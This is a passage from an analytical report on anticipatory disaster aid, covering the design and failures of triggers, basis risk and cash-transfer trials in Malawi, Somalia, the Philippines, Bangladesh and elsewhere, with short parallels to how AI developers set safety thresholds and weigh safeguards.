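If acting costs *C* and prevents a loss *L*, the largest possible regret is *C* for acting and *L* − *C* for waiting. Minimax regret therefore favours acting when *L* is more than twice *C*. The cost-loss rule gives the same answer when the chance of a flood is 50%. So with these two actions, a planner who uses minimax regret to avoid guessing a probability acts as if that chance were 50%, which is too high for a hazard that comes once in ten years.

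Another weakness is that the rule's answer can depend on options nobody chooses. Suppose the farmer deciding whether to buy the $50 protection could also plant extra rice on the flood plain, which would earn $120 in a dry year and lose $300 in a flood. Planting has a largest regret of $250, so the farmer rejects it. But it raises the largest regret of buying protection to $170, because in a dry year the farmer could have earned $120 and instead paid $50. Waiting has a largest regret of $150, which is now the smallest of the three, so the rule's answer switches to waiting.

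Minimax regret is still useful when nobody can defend any probability, as is often the case with AI. It also weighs the two kinds of mistake more evenly than Bailey's officials did, because it counts the regret of paying late as well as that of paying for nothing. But an almost unlimited loss dominates the result, as it does under the cost-loss rule.

### Which AI safeguards would a developer regret?

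An AI developer can compare safeguards by what each would cost if the model turned out to be harmless. The ranking below is a judgement, because costs vary between companies and few are public.

| Safeguard | What is lost if the danger was overestimated | What is still gained | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better security for model weights | Money, and some inconvenience for staff | Protection against thieves and competitors | Low |
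| Monitoring for misuse | Money and some of users' privacy | Detection of fraud and other ordinary crime | Low, if the developer limits what it collects |
| Filters on dangerous subjects | Answers to legitimate questions | Experience in building filters | Low to medium |
| Access for approved users only | Use by everyone else, including small research groups | Early reports of faults | Medium |
| A delay of a few weeks | A few weeks of use and income | Time for more tests | Medium |
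| A pause of many months | Long-delayed benefits, and perhaps the developer's lead | Time for safety research | High |

Security is the closest to a no-regret action, because a company has good reason to protect an expensive model even if the model can't help anyone build a weapon. Basic security shouldn't have to wait for a trigger, just as a poor village shouldn't have to wait for one to get soap. A long pause is the furthest from a no-regret action, because nobody can recover the lost time. When Anthropic acted as a precaution in May 2025, it chose filters and security and still released the model.

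An action that is easy to justify after a false alarm may still protect people poorly. Chlorine tablets are a low-regret purchase, but they won't get anyone out of a flooded house. Similarly, monitoring might catch careless criminals but miss a skilled one. A developer that took only the steps it would never regret could leave most of a serious danger in place, so ranking actions by regret is more useful for deciding what to do first than for judging whether enough has been done.

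Critics can also object that calling a safeguard "no-regret" hides the burdens it places on other people. Suppose users ask a model ten million legitimate biology questions a month and a filter wrongly blocks one in a thousand. If each of those 10,000 refusals wastes 15 minutes of the user's time, users lose 2,500 hours a month, none of which appears in the developer's accounts. Some of those users may be working on vaccines. When a company monitors how people use its model, its software, and sometimes its staff, examine private conversations. If a developer withholds a model's weights, outside researchers may be unable to check its claims about the model's safety.

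The best reply is to stop calling these safeguards harmless and measure the harm they do. A developer can publish how often its filters block legitimate questions and let approved researchers apply for an exemption. Even counting that harm, a filter is usually much easier to reverse than a long pause or the public release of weights, which nobody can take back. The objection therefore doesn't weaken the case for using these safeguards before more disruptive ones.

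A month's supply of chlorine tablets runs out by itself, but a filter on an AI model stays until someone removes it. A manager who removes one shortly before an attack can expect far more blame than one who leaves it in place for years. The fear of blame that makes aid officials slow to act could also make a developer slow to remove a safeguard. If the developer set a review date when introducing the safeguard, and named the evidence that would justify removing it, the manager would have the same protection from blame that a trigger gives an aid official.

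## What happens when a trigger misses a disaster?

When a trigger misses a disaster, a family may get nothing until post-shock aid arrives, and a government that was counting on a payout has to look for money in the middle of a crisis. A false alarm, by contrast, leaves a family with a water kit it didn't need. Insurers use the term basis risk for the chance of either error, which arises when the measured indicator diverges from the real harm and the payout doesn't match the need. Investors can accept both errors if they balance out over the years. Harris and Cardenes (2020), in *Basis risk in disaster risk financing for humanitarian action*, point out that aid agencies can't, because a life saved next year doesn't make up for one lost this year.

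### Malawi, 2016: the wrong maize

In 2015 Malawi's government paid $4.7 million for a season of drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union. The insurer's computer model compares satellite estimates of rainfall with the water a crop needs. It then estimates how many people the shortfall will affect and what helping them will cost. Malawi would receive a payout if the model estimated that more than 1.39 million people were affected.

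The rains failed, and in April 2016 the president declared an emergency. In May a government committee working with UN agencies found that 6.5 million people would need food aid. The model estimated 20,594, so no payout was due. According to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, the model also put those people in the centre of the country, while field surveys found the worst hunger in the south.

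African Risk Capacity (2016) reports that the satellite rainfall estimates agreed with Malawi's own rain gauges. The error was that the model used maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, when many farmers had switched to a 90-day variety. The faster variety has no time to recover if rain returns later in the season, as slower maize can. When the insurer corrected the crop, the estimate rose to about 2 million people and the policy paid $8.1 million. The money arrived in January 2017, though Malawi had expected any payout in May 2016. It covered about 2% of the $395 million that the government and the UN thought the response would cost.

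Even the corrected figure was less than a third of the committee's. The model counted only people harmed by that season's lack of rain, although a bad harvest the year before had nearly emptied the grain reserve and maize prices had risen by more than 60%. It also compared the season with the previous five years, most of which had been dry, so only two districts looked unusually short of rain. Similarly, floods in Jamaica did $400 million of damage in May 2017, but the model used there ignored farm losses and estimated $100 million, too little for a payout.

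African Risk Capacity rejects ActionAid's conclusion that the insurance failed, and calls many of its claims inaccurate or misleading. Accounts also differ on how the payout came about. The insurer told Reeves that it had simply corrected the crop, while a senior Malawian official said the insurer had refused a review and the government had to take its case to the board. On either account, the scheme lacked an agreed procedure for challenging a decision not to pay. Germany, one of the insurer's main backers, worried about setting a precedent for negotiating payouts when the agreed conditions had not been met. That worry is reasonable, because an insurer can't price its policies if it gives way to pressure after a disaster.

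Most of the insurer's fixes therefore apply before the season starts. African Risk Capacity's *Planned Improvements in Quality Assurance and Control to Africa RiskView* (2017) describes tests of how much the result changes when one input changes, a checklist that local experts complete before a country can buy a policy, and an outside review committee for each country. It also proposes involving farmers' groups and seed associations, who are likely to know which maize people are planting. These checks take time and staff, but they add no false alarms and leave little to dispute once a drought begins.

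Malawi did not renew its policy the next season. It later bought separate cover for different regions. That cover paid at least $14.2 million after the driest season since 1981, according to Artemis' *Malawi to receive parametric drought insurance payout from ARC*. An earlier scheme had used a national average and never paid out, because good rain in one part of the country always offset drought in another.

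### The pandemic facility: too many conditions

The World Bank launched its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa had shown how slowly money arrives in an outbreak. The facility had a cash window, which paid out when a steering body approved a request, and an insurance window, which offered up to $425 million from private investors. The investors lost their money if an outbreak met every condition in the contract and otherwise got it back with interest.

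For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions:

- at least 250 cases
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- exponential growth in cases, as calculated by an outside firm.

The insurance did not pay for Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo because of the border condition. It would have paid $45 million once an outbreak had killed 250 people, and more at 750, but a Bank official told Strohecker, a Reuters reporter, that the cases or deaths had to be in more than one country. Responding to an outbreak that kills hundreds of people in one country can take as much money as responding to one that kills the same number in two. The cash window, which had no such condition, paid $11.4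 million in 2018 and $50 million in 2019.

COVID-19 did meet all the conditions, but slowly. Cases first grew fast enough in the week starting 31 March 2020, but the calculation needed a second week of data, so the firm's report came out on 16 April. On 27 April the steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. The Bank notes that its poorest members then had only 4,653 reported cases, 0.62% of the world's total, which makes the payout look early. Meenan points out in *The future of pandemic financing* that these cases were already spread over 59 countries, so the signs of a severe crisis had been clear well before.

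Each extra condition makes a payout less likely and so lowers the premium. The growth condition may also have had a technical purpose, since case counts fluctuate early in an outbreak and 12 weeks of data give a steadier picture. But conditions that seem easy to meet individually can be very strict together. If six independent conditions each hold in 90% of serious outbreaks, all six will hold in only about 53%. Real conditions tend to occur together, so the true figure would be higher, but adding a condition can never reduce the number of misses.

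A trigger with a single definition can still miss a disaster if that definition is too narrow. In 2014, flash floods cost the Solomon Islands about 9% of a year's national income. The country's insurance policy covered tropical cyclones, but the storm that caused the floods was only a tropical depression, so the country received no payout and left the scheme.

The Bank let the insurance lapse in July 2020 rather than fix it, and closed the facility in April 2021. Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* criticises that decision, arguing that the Bank should have improved the experiment. The cash window came closest to a fix, but its payouts were discretionary. A country with an outbreak depended on the agreement of Australia, Germany and Japan, the three donors that held all the votes.

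### Typhoon Man-yi, 2024: too little time

Under the UN's plan for typhoons in the Philippines, the action trigger counted only if forecasts met it at least 72 hours before landfall, because agencies needed that long to carry out their work. Forecasts of Man-yi met the readiness trigger on 13 November 2024, and the storm made landfall on 16 November with winds above 185 kilometres an hour. The deadline for the action trigger therefore fell at about the same time as the readiness trigger was met, whereas agencies on the Jamuna had a week between the two.

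CERF redirected $7 million planned for early action to rapid response after the storm, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data. People still had some protection. OCHA's *Philippines* (2024) records that more than 719,000 had evacuated before landfall. In addition, 639 households moved their boats to safety under a separate FAO plan with its own trigger.

After a review, the agencies added a third trigger for the last 72 hours. OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework Philippines* (2025) sets it at sustained winds of 185 kilometres an hour, as reported by the national weather service. The agencies must also agree to act, after considering whether damaging winds will cover at least half of a region.

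This repair leads to more payouts. The action trigger has a return period of 3.4 years and the new trigger 4.5 years, so the chance that at least one is reached in a given year is between 29% and 52%, depending on how often both are reached in the same year. The repair also brings back a meeting when there is least time for one. Money that arrives a day before landfall comes too late to fund three days of work before the storm, so the plan now includes aid that agencies deliver in the weeks afterward.

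Forecasts gave more warning of Typhoon Uwan in November 2025. They met the readiness trigger five days before the predicted landfall and the action trigger four days before. WFP's *Anticipatory Action to mitigate the impacts of Super Typhoon Uwan* (2025) reports that cash payments reached 210,000 people. WFP did not need the late trigger for Uwan, so this success is little evidence of whether the repair works.

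CERF had tried another way to save time when Cyclone Chido approached Mozambique in December 2024. Two days before landfall, the UN's relief chief approved $4 million on condition that the winds were still dangerous when the storm reached the coast. They were, and CERF released the money immediately. This approach avoids paying for a storm that weakens at sea, but people receive help only after the storm has hit.

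### Somalia, 2011: warnings with no money attached

In March 2011 FEWS NET, a famine-warning service funded by the United States, predicted that the worst case would bring local famine to southern Somalia, and that even average rains would leave food supplies critical until May or June. But no rule tied any warning to a payment. Donors had given $309 million by 20 July, when the UN declared famine, and the total was $625 million a month later. The declaration worked like a trigger, but its threshold was too high to allow early action. *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) reports about 258,000 deaths.

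The aid agencies had not raised their appeal as the warnings grew worse, because they thought it politically unrealistic to expect donors to pay. Warnings also did not reliably reach someone who could act on them. Bailey found that staff in country offices might email a warning to headquarters and then feel they had done their part.

A funding trigger alone would not have prevented the famine. Seal and Bailey argue that agencies need five things to respond in time: staff or partners on the ground, access to the people in need, money, the capacity to deliver, and legal protection. WFP had withdrawn from southern Somalia in January 2010, and al-Shabaab then banned it from returning. Aid workers also feared prosecution under American anti-terrorism law. But the Somali Red Crescent, Médecins Sans Frontières and Islamic charities could still work in areas al-Shabaab controlled. Funding them earlier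 would probably have saved some lives.

FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) concludes that better warnings won't prevent such crises unless someone has an incentive to act early. In 2014 a regional summit called for common triggers and standard procedures for passing warnings to decision-makers, according to IFRC's *Early Warning Early Action* (2014). Start Network's *Start Ready Structuring Report* (2023) describes one such arrangement, with £750,000 set aside for a Somali drought of a severity expected about once in 3.5 years. Famines are much rarer than that, so most payouts will come in years when no famine would have followed. The sum is tiny compared with the $316 million that donors gave in the month after the declaration.

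This repair reduces discretion, whereas the new trigger in the Philippines added some. Seal and Bailey expect donor governments to resist the repair because a government that can't withhold money loses influence over where it goes.

### Second indicators, overrides and reserves

A second indicator is the most obvious protection against a wrong model. Suppose two drought indicators each miss 30% of droughts and give a false alarm in 10% of normal years, and their errors are unrelated.

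| Rule | Droughts missed | Normal years with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 30% | 10% |
| Pay if either is met | 9% | 19% |
| Pay only if both are met | 51% | 1% |

A second indicator helps less if it contains the same error as the first. Two models that both assumed slow-growing maize would both have missed the Malawian drought. Harris and Cardenes therefore suggest checking the main model against different kinds of evidence, such as soil moisture, another reference crop, food prices and reports from villages.

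Two policies can also cover different parts of a season. In 2023 African Risk Capacity tried an early-season policy in Malawi and Zambia alongside its ordinary one. The early policy paid nothing because enough rain fell at sowing time, but drought followed. The ordinary policy paid Malawi $11.2 million in August 2024, months after the government had declared a disaster, according to AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (2024). Scherer and Shumba's *Leveraging insurance for anticipatory action* (2025) reports that the early policy did pay the following season, but the money came late because the satellite data and approval process were slow.

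Experts who can override a trigger can catch things that no indicator covers. Harris and Cardenes propose a standing panel that must decide by a deadline, perhaps weeks for a drought and hours for a storm, and a neutral arbitrator for disputes. Only data named in the contract could change an insurance payment, but a more flexible fund could release money on softer evidence. This limits lobbying, but experts can still overestimate a hazard, as they did with Storm Chalane in Mozambique.

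The third option is to hold money back for misses, as Start Network does with £100,000 of its £5.5 million pool. One drought payout from the pool is £600,000 or £750,000, so the reserve could cover at most a sixth of one missed payout. A larger reserve would leave less for the hazards that the triggers do catch, and someone would still have to decide what counts as a miss. How much to hold depends on how bad misses are compared with false alarms.

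### What the same failures would look like in AI

The parallels below are inferences from how AI developers set their thresholds, not from known failures of AI triggers.

For AI, a wrong model would be a test based on outdated assumptions about how people use AI. If testers question a single chatbot while users run teams of agents with software tools, a low score may be accurate but irrelevant, like a drought estimate for a crop that farmers have stopped planting. The other fault in Malawi was comparing only with recent years, and the fixed baselines that Anthropic and OpenAI use guard against that.

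OpenAI's procedure has four stages, from the first automated test to the leaders' decision, and a real danger must pass all of them to trigger a response. If it had a 90% chance of passing each stage, it would pass all four only 66% of the time. A trigger's definitions can also exclude real disasters. A capability that could kill several hundred people might fall below OpenAI's cut-off for severe harm, much as Congo's Ebola outbreaks fell outside the insurance.

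If a trigger gave too little lead time, the developer would confirm a capability after safeguards should have been ready. A developer can hold back a release during a gap like the three weeks OpenAI needed for Astra, but its own staff may already be using the model.

The AI equivalent of the Somalia case would be a worrying test result, or a warning from staff or outside researchers, with no rule linking it to a safeguard. The three frameworks without capability thresholds are the most vulnerable to this. Even with thresholds, harm can occur before a company declares that its model has reached one.

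A miss by an AI trigger could also be harder to notice than any of these four. The Malawian error was discovered because a committee outside the insurance company had counted the people who needed food. If only the developer tests a model, there may be no independent result to compare with the developer's.

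## Did acting early do better than responding afterwards?

Sending aid before a flood achieves little if the same aid would do as much good a month later. Researchers have tested early aid in three ways, which people often confuse when they say it "works". Comparing families who received early aid with families who received nothing shows whether the aid helped. Comparing them with families who received the same amount later shows whether the timing helped. Comparing costs shows whether acting early saves money. Several good trials now test timing, but the evidence on cost is limited.

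### Early aid against no aid

The first large study, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021), examined the Jamuna flood of July 2020, when WFP sent $53 each to 23,434 households by mobile payment. The researchers surveyed 8,954 households ten to twelve weeks after the payments. Some had received the money. Others were on the same lists of vulnerable families but had received nothing, either because WFP couldn't reach them by phone in the five days it had to confirm names or because they didn't use bKash, the only mobile payment company WFP had hired.

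During the flood, 28% of families without the cash went at least one whole day without eating. Families who received it were 36% less likely to do so, a difference of 10 percentage points. Three months later, recipients' children were still slightly more likely to eat three meals a day. Recipients had also moved more people and animals to safety, lost fewer possessions and taken on less high-cost debt.

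WFP did not choose the recipients at random, because withholding help from some families during a flood would have conflicted with humanitarian principles. The study instead compares families who had a working bKash account with families who didn't, and those with accounts might have been better connected to begin with. The study found that both groups used phones and mobile money to the same extent, which makes a large hidden difference less likely but doesn't rule one out.

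The estimates also changed when the researchers revised the study. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2024) put the reduction in days without food at 52%, based on what part of the sample remembered in a later survey. The 2021 version found that recipients evacuated more but did not take significantly more steps to prepare overall, while the 2024 version found a significant increase in those steps. Both versions show less hunger among recipients, but 36% is a rough figure. Five months after the payments, adults in recipient households still ate better than those in other households, but the other households had caught up on children's meals and life satisfaction.

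The flood peaked on different days in different villages, so the researchers could also check whether a day's delay mattered. Adults ate slightly better for each day earlier the cash arrived. By a rough calculation in the 2021 version, the benefit would disappear if the cash didn't arrive within 12 days of the local peak. But the researchers say they did not test early aid against a conventional response.

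In Mongolia the danger is the dzud, an extreme winter that often follows a dry summer that has left animals underfed. In the winter of 2017–18 the Mongolian Red Cross gave 2,000 herding households about $100 each and a kit of fish oil, hoof ointment and mineral blocks for their animals. *The effectiveness of forecast-based humanitarian assistance in anticipation of extreme winters* (Gros, Easton-Calabria and colleagues) compared 223 of these households with 223 that had narrowly failed to qualify. Recipients lost horses at about half the rate of the other households, and more of their young goats and sheep survived.

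The aid made no detectable difference to deaths among other adult animals, or to families' food, borrowing or stress. The aid was small compared with what herders were already doing. More than nine in ten households in both groups had taken precautions, mostly by buying hay. The typical loan was around $1,000, ten times the cash grant.

One result from this study is only weak evidence that faster help works better, even though the difference is large. Recipients who said their help came after January lost almost five times as large a share of their horses as those who said it came earlier. But the distributors recorded sending all the cash in December and handing out the kits in January. Some herders may have collected their help late. Others may have misremembered the date, and a herder whose horses died could easily remember the help as coming too late.

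A second Mongolian study used random selection. In the winter of 2020–21, the charity People in Need paid herders an average of $236 after official risk maps warned of a dzud. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in the Context of Weather Disasters* (Mogge, Röckert and Krähnert, 2025) found that about seven months later, recipients who started with smaller herds owned more animals than similar herders who didn't get the cash. They also invested more in their herds and ate more of their own livestock. The researchers found no effect when they included richer herders.

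This trial also included a partial false alarm, which is rare. RWI's *From forecasts to action*, a summary from the German research institute where the team works, reports that extreme conditions occurred in only a third of the study region, so some herders received money for a disaster that did not reach them. Mogge and colleagues found no sign that the benefit depended on how bad the winter was, though a study with under 1,000 households could have missed such a difference. If the benefit was the same, the money also helped herders who escaped the extreme conditions, but the forecast added little.

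### Early aid against later aid of the same value

To measure the effect of timing, researchers have to give everyone the same sum and vary only the date. Christian, Dunsch and colleagues did this with the World Food Programme in Nepal and Bangladesh (*Fast Action for Floods*, 2025). They randomly assigned whole villages to receive cash either as soon as a flood trigger released it or weeks after the flood.

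| | Nepal, 2022 | Bangladesh, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Villages** | 138 | 300 |
| **Households in the first survey** | 2,212 | 4,721 |
| **Cash per household** | $115 | $41 |
| **Share of a month's minimum food budget** | 80% | 39% |
| **Flood peak** | 9 October | 6 July |
| **Early cash** | From 11 October | From 4 July |
| **Later cash** | Late November | Early August |
| **First survey, before the later payment** | Early November | July |
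| **Second survey, after both payments** | Mid-January | Mid-August |
| **Last survey** | Late May | September |

Nobody could know when or where a flood would come, so the World Food Programme listed in advance about 12,500 vulnerable households in Nepal and had its survey team wait for a trigger. It skipped the usual survey beforehand and used its own records to check that the two groups were alike. Every household in the trial eventually received cash, so none was denied help for the sake of the research.

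The early group was eating better in the first survey, when only it had received money. Its score for the variety and frequency of food was 2.4% higher in the two countries combined, and the share of households with an acceptable diet was 4.2 percentage points higher, mostly because more households ate meat. People in the early group relied 6.8% less on coping methods such as cutting meals. Their symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.10 standard deviations lower, and they rated their lives 0.18 standard deviations higher.

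The food gains were clearer in Nepal, where families received almost three times as much money. In Bangladesh, the improvement in the main food score was too small to distinguish from chance, although two other measures of food insecurity improved. Bangladeshi families who were paid early had borrowed $9 less and saved $3 more than those still waiting.

By the second survey, the later group had its cash too, and the researchers found no significant difference in food or wellbeing. The same was true in the last survey, except that the early group in Bangladesh still used harmful coping methods about 4% less. By the end, early cash had not led to detectably larger investments, higher farm output or more possessions in either country.

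The early group was better off for some weeks and never fell behind. Christian and colleagues call this a pure gain because families who spent their money in July could have been worse off in August than families who had just been paid, but they were not. Humphrey and Kurtz (2026) agree that there was no trade-off but point out in *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?*, a synthesis for the aid organisation Mercy Corps, that the total gain may be modest. Both interpretations fit the figures. Weeks of hunger matter to a family even if a later survey doesn't detect their effects, but a 2.4% better food score for about a month is a small improvement.

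The two groups might have had equal results in the second survey because the effect of the early cash had worn off and the later cash had done nothing. To check this, the researchers had a third group of Bangladeshi villages wait until 6 September for payment. In mid-August, about six weeks after receiving only $41, the early group was still eating better than these unpaid families. The group paid in early August also seemed to be doing better than the unpaid families, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

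Not all of the trial's "early" payments arrived before the flooding peaked. In Nepal, forecasts met the trigger only a day before the river peaked. About 46% of the early group received their cash three days after the peak, and it took two weeks to reach more than 90%, so the trial there compared fast relief with slow relief. In Bangladesh, the money arrived only two days before the peak, which left little time to do anything but buy food or leave.

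However, the later groups waited only a month for cash in Bangladesh and six weeks in Nepal, while cash after a flood often takes two or three months. The trial may therefore understate how much families gain when early aid replaces the usual response.

A more important limit for judging triggers is that the researchers chose every recipient in both groups before the flood. In practice, an agency that waits can see which villages are under water and pay people there, while one that acts on a forecast will pay some families who stay dry and miss others who are flooded. Because the trial used the same advance list for the later group and measured two floods that did happen, its results don't reflect the harm from wrong forecasts.

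### Larger sums and slower hazards

Families in north-east Nigeria received much more money and had much more time. The International Rescue Committee's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* (2023) describes a trial with 1,450 households in Adamawa state, where people face both floods and the conflict involving the armed group Boko Haram. Half the households, chosen at random, received $400 on 27 and 28 July 2022, when a flood-monitoring system reached its threshold, and the rest received the same amount on 7 November.

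Households paid before the flood did more to prepare for it, such as harvesting crops early, storing food and moving family members to safety. They also put more money into farm equipment and livestock. According to the International Rescue Committee's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners*, 57% of them invested in productive assets, compared with 44% of those paid afterwards. But *Anticipatory cash transfers for climate resilience* (Balana, Adeyanju and colleagues, 2023) found no significant difference in spending on food or other consumption.

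These results seem to be the reverse of those in Bangladesh and Nepal, where early cash improved meals but not assets. Part of the difference comes from the timing of the survey. In Nigeria, researchers surveyed people only once after the payments, in December, about a month after the later group was paid. A survey at that point was better suited to detecting lasting changes than temporary relief, and it would not have shown whether early recipients ate better in September.

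The gap in investment may partly reflect timing. By December, early recipients had had their cash for more than four months and the others for about one, so some of the later group may not have bought their goats yet. Long floods and poor access had also delayed the later payment by about two months, so the trial compared early cash with unusually slow relief. The early harvests and evacuations are firmer evidence, because the later payment came in November, too late to help anyone harvest or evacuate before the August flood.

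For drought, the best comparison comes from Niger, where the government uses a satellite-based index to estimate whether crops have had enough water. If the index is 10% below its long-term median at the end of the growing season, payments can begin three to five months sooner than ordinary aid, according to the World Bank's *Tackling food insecurity with satellites and cash*. The trigger was first met in November 2021.

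*The Earlier the Better?* (Pople, Premand and colleagues, 2025) randomly varied the timing of aid. Some households received large transfers before the lean season, the months when last year's grain runs out. Others received conventional aid during the lean season, and others received smaller payments throughout the year. Large early transfers improved living standards and mental health more than conventional aid did, both before and during the lean season. The difference disappeared after the lean season and was still absent nine months later. Early cash changed when people borrowed, but the researchers detected no effect on how they made a living.

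This is close to the result from Bangladesh and Nepal, even though drought gave people months to prepare instead of days. In one respect it is stronger evidence for acting early, because the early group did better even during the lean season, when recipients of conventional aid were getting help at the intended time.

An older project in Niger suggests that acting earlier is not always enough. Concern Worldwide's *Evidence from a cash transfer project in Niger* describes a trial that started seasonal cash transfers two months sooner, in the hope of reducing acute malnutrition among children under five. Families' access to food improved for a while before the lean season, but the trial found no evidence that the earlier start reduced acute malnutrition. The payments were timed by the calendar rather than a forecast, so the trial tested early payment but not triggers.

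### When early aid protects what people own

Mercy Corps tried to explain why early cash sometimes only delivers relief sooner and sometimes lets people keep assets they would otherwise lose. Humphrey and Kurtz identify three conditions that make protecting assets more likely. The shock has to be severe enough to threaten people's future income, the sum has to be large enough to pay for something that would reduce the loss, and there has to be something useful to do in the time available, such as reinforcing a shelter or buying fodder.

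*Anticipatory versus Post-Shock Transfers* (de Brauw and Bloem, 2024) offers a sensible theory of why acting early could work better. It models a farming family that earns some of its income from crops and some from assets such as animals and tools. Only cash that arrives before a drought can change what the family plants or protects in advance. The family may then spend less time on its crops and more on protecting its assets, which might lower its harvest income at first. Researchers who measured only current income could therefore mistake successful protection for failure.

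The studies support the three conditions unevenly, as a comparison of their results shows.

| Study | Early cash compared with | Early cash | Effect on assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mongolia, 2017–18** | No aid | $100 and an animal-care kit | Fewer horses died |
| **Bangladesh, 2020** | No aid | $53 | Fewer losses |
| **Mongolia, 2020–21** | No aid | $236 | Larger herds among poorer herders |
| **Nepal, 2022** | Later cash | $115 | None found |
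| **Nigeria, 2022** | Later cash | $400 | More invested |
| **Bangladesh, 2024** | Later cash | $41 | None found |
| **Niger** | Conventional aid in the lean season | Large transfers | No effect on livelihoods found |

All three comparisons of early cash with no aid found that it gave assets some protection. Of the four comparisons with later aid, only the Nigerian one found a benefit of that kind. Much of the pattern could therefore come from what the researchers compared early cash with, rather than from the severity of the shock or the size of the payment. Humphrey and Kurtz use the Mongolian results as evidence that early aid achieves things that post-shock aid can't, but neither Mongolian study included a group that was paid afterwards. The claim is plausible, since hay can't help animals that have already died, but it hasn't been tested directly.

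Severity is the least certain of the three. Humphrey and Kurtz acknowledge that no evaluation was designed to test it. They call the floods in Nepal and Bangladesh relatively moderate, but Christian and colleagues call the Bangladeshi flood severe and cite reports of deaths in the Nepali one. In Mongolia, where researchers could compare places with worse and milder winters, they found no difference in the effect. A future trial would need to choose its measure of severity before anyone saw the results.

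The evidence on the size and form of the payment is better, because researchers have deliberately varied the form. In an FAO study in Somalia, described by Humphrey and Kurtz, some households received $210 at once before a forecast drought and others received three monthly payments of $70. Both arrangements improved people's food and finances, but only the single payment significantly reduced livestock losses. Herders need to buy fodder or pay a vet while their animals are still healthy, and $70 may not be enough. Mercy Corps similarly found in Iraq, outside any early-warning scheme, that single payments led to more large purchases, such as house repairs, while instalments were better at keeping everyday spending steady.

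The evidence on the total amount is weaker than it looks. Humphrey and Kurtz describe the transfers in Bangladesh and Nepal as typically $40–60, but the Nepali families in the trial received $115. This was more than the herders received in 2017–18, when $100 and a kit apparently helped to save horses. A transfer's size also means little unless we know how much the protective action costs. In Bangladesh, even $53 could pay to move a family and its cow by boat, while a herder's winter feed may cost many times that.

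The Mongolian kits may have helped in a way that cash couldn't, because cash can't buy mineral blocks that local shops don't stock. But all the households in that programme received both cash and a kit, so the researchers couldn't tell which had helped. Anticipation Hub's *Acting early, but to what end?*, a shorter version of the Mercy Corps synthesis, wrongly links the kits to the $236 payments, which came from a different programme three years later. In another case, advance information seems to have helped. A 2022 WFP analysis, which de Brauw and Bloem cite, found that households given both cash and advance information did better than those given only cash.

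The condition that people need something useful to do is the most convincing, partly because it is close to common sense. In Nigeria, people knew which crops to cut and where to go. In the Horn of Africa drought of 2021, Somali herders heard the forecasts but had only bad choices. Selling animals early would mean a loss if the rains improved, and moving the herd could take it into areas with fighting. Early cash would have fed those families, but it would not have made either choice safe. An AI developer would face a similar problem if its tests showed signs of a danger for which it had no safeguard ready.

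Agencies could use the three conditions as a checklist when designing a plan, as long as they treat them as hypotheses. An agency that wants to save livestock should find out what saving them costs, pay that amount in one go, and check that herders can buy what they need. If the aim is to keep people fed, smaller payments may be enough, and early payment hasn't failed if the families paid later catch up with those paid early.

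### What a dollar of early action saves

Supporters of early action often claim that it pays for itself. Anticipation Hub's *An approach that works* cites FAO figures from 2025 that show returns for each dollar spent ranging from $1.36 in El Salvador to $2.98 in Honduras. Interpreting these ratios requires knowing what happens in years when the forecast is wrong and what the money would have achieved if the agency had waited.

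False alarms can turn a gain into a loss. Suppose each scheme's ratio of benefits to costs covers only the cases in which the hazard arrived, and that aid given after a false alarm brings no benefit. If half of all alarms are false, the return per dollar falls from $2.98 to $1.49 in Honduras and from $1.36 to $0.68 in El Salvador. By the cost-loss rule, the Honduran scheme would break even if about 34% of its alarms were right. The Salvadoran scheme would need about 74%, which is higher than most flood triggers with a published record have achieved.

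Cash can still help people when the alarm is false, so assuming that it brings no benefit is too harsh, though the assumption is fair for evacuation or an early harvest. If half the alarms were false, the scheme in El Salvador would break even if each dollar paid out after a false alarm still did 64 cents' worth of good. A benefit-cost ratio should therefore be reported with the share of alarms that were right and the value of the aid when they were wrong.

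Early action should also be compared with the aid it replaces. A return of $1.36 per dollar compared with doing nothing doesn't show that acting early is better, because aid after a shock also does some good. If that later aid returned $1.20 per dollar, the advantage of acting early would be 16 cents. *Cost effectiveness of anticipatory action* (de Brauw, 2025), a study of Lesotho, Madagascar and Mozambique, defines the question this way, as the costs and benefits of early action relative to standard aid after a shock.

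A return of this kind also does not necessarily save the agency money, because most of the benefit goes to the families. The donor saves money only if it would otherwise have paid for a larger response later. In Bangladesh and Nepal, both groups received the same sum, so the trial could show a gain for families without showing any saving for WFP.

The trial's results give a rough idea of what acting early costs. Suppose an agency wants to give $41 to each of 100 families who will be flooded, and half its alarms are false. It has to make 200 payments, costing $8,200. If it waited until it could see the flooding, it would make only 100 payments, costing $4,100. Using the combined estimate for the two countries, the extra $4,100 would mean that about four more of the flooded families had an acceptable diet for roughly a month, at a cost of nearly $1,000 per additional family.

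That would be poor value if better food were the only benefit. But the calculation leaves out people's improved mental health, the expensive loans they avoided, and any good the cash did for the 100 families who stayed dry. It also leaves out the cost of surveying damage before sending post-shock aid. It mainly shows why evidence that early action helps families isn't enough to tell whether it is the better use of a limited fund.

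In Mongolia, the average payment was $236, and about a third of the study region had an extreme winter. If recipients were spread evenly over the region, the charity spent about $700 for each household that faced one. Poorer herders seem to have gained in milder places too, so $700 is too high an estimate of the cost of helping them. Richer herders also got the money, but with no measurable benefit, so better targeting might have saved more than a better forecast.

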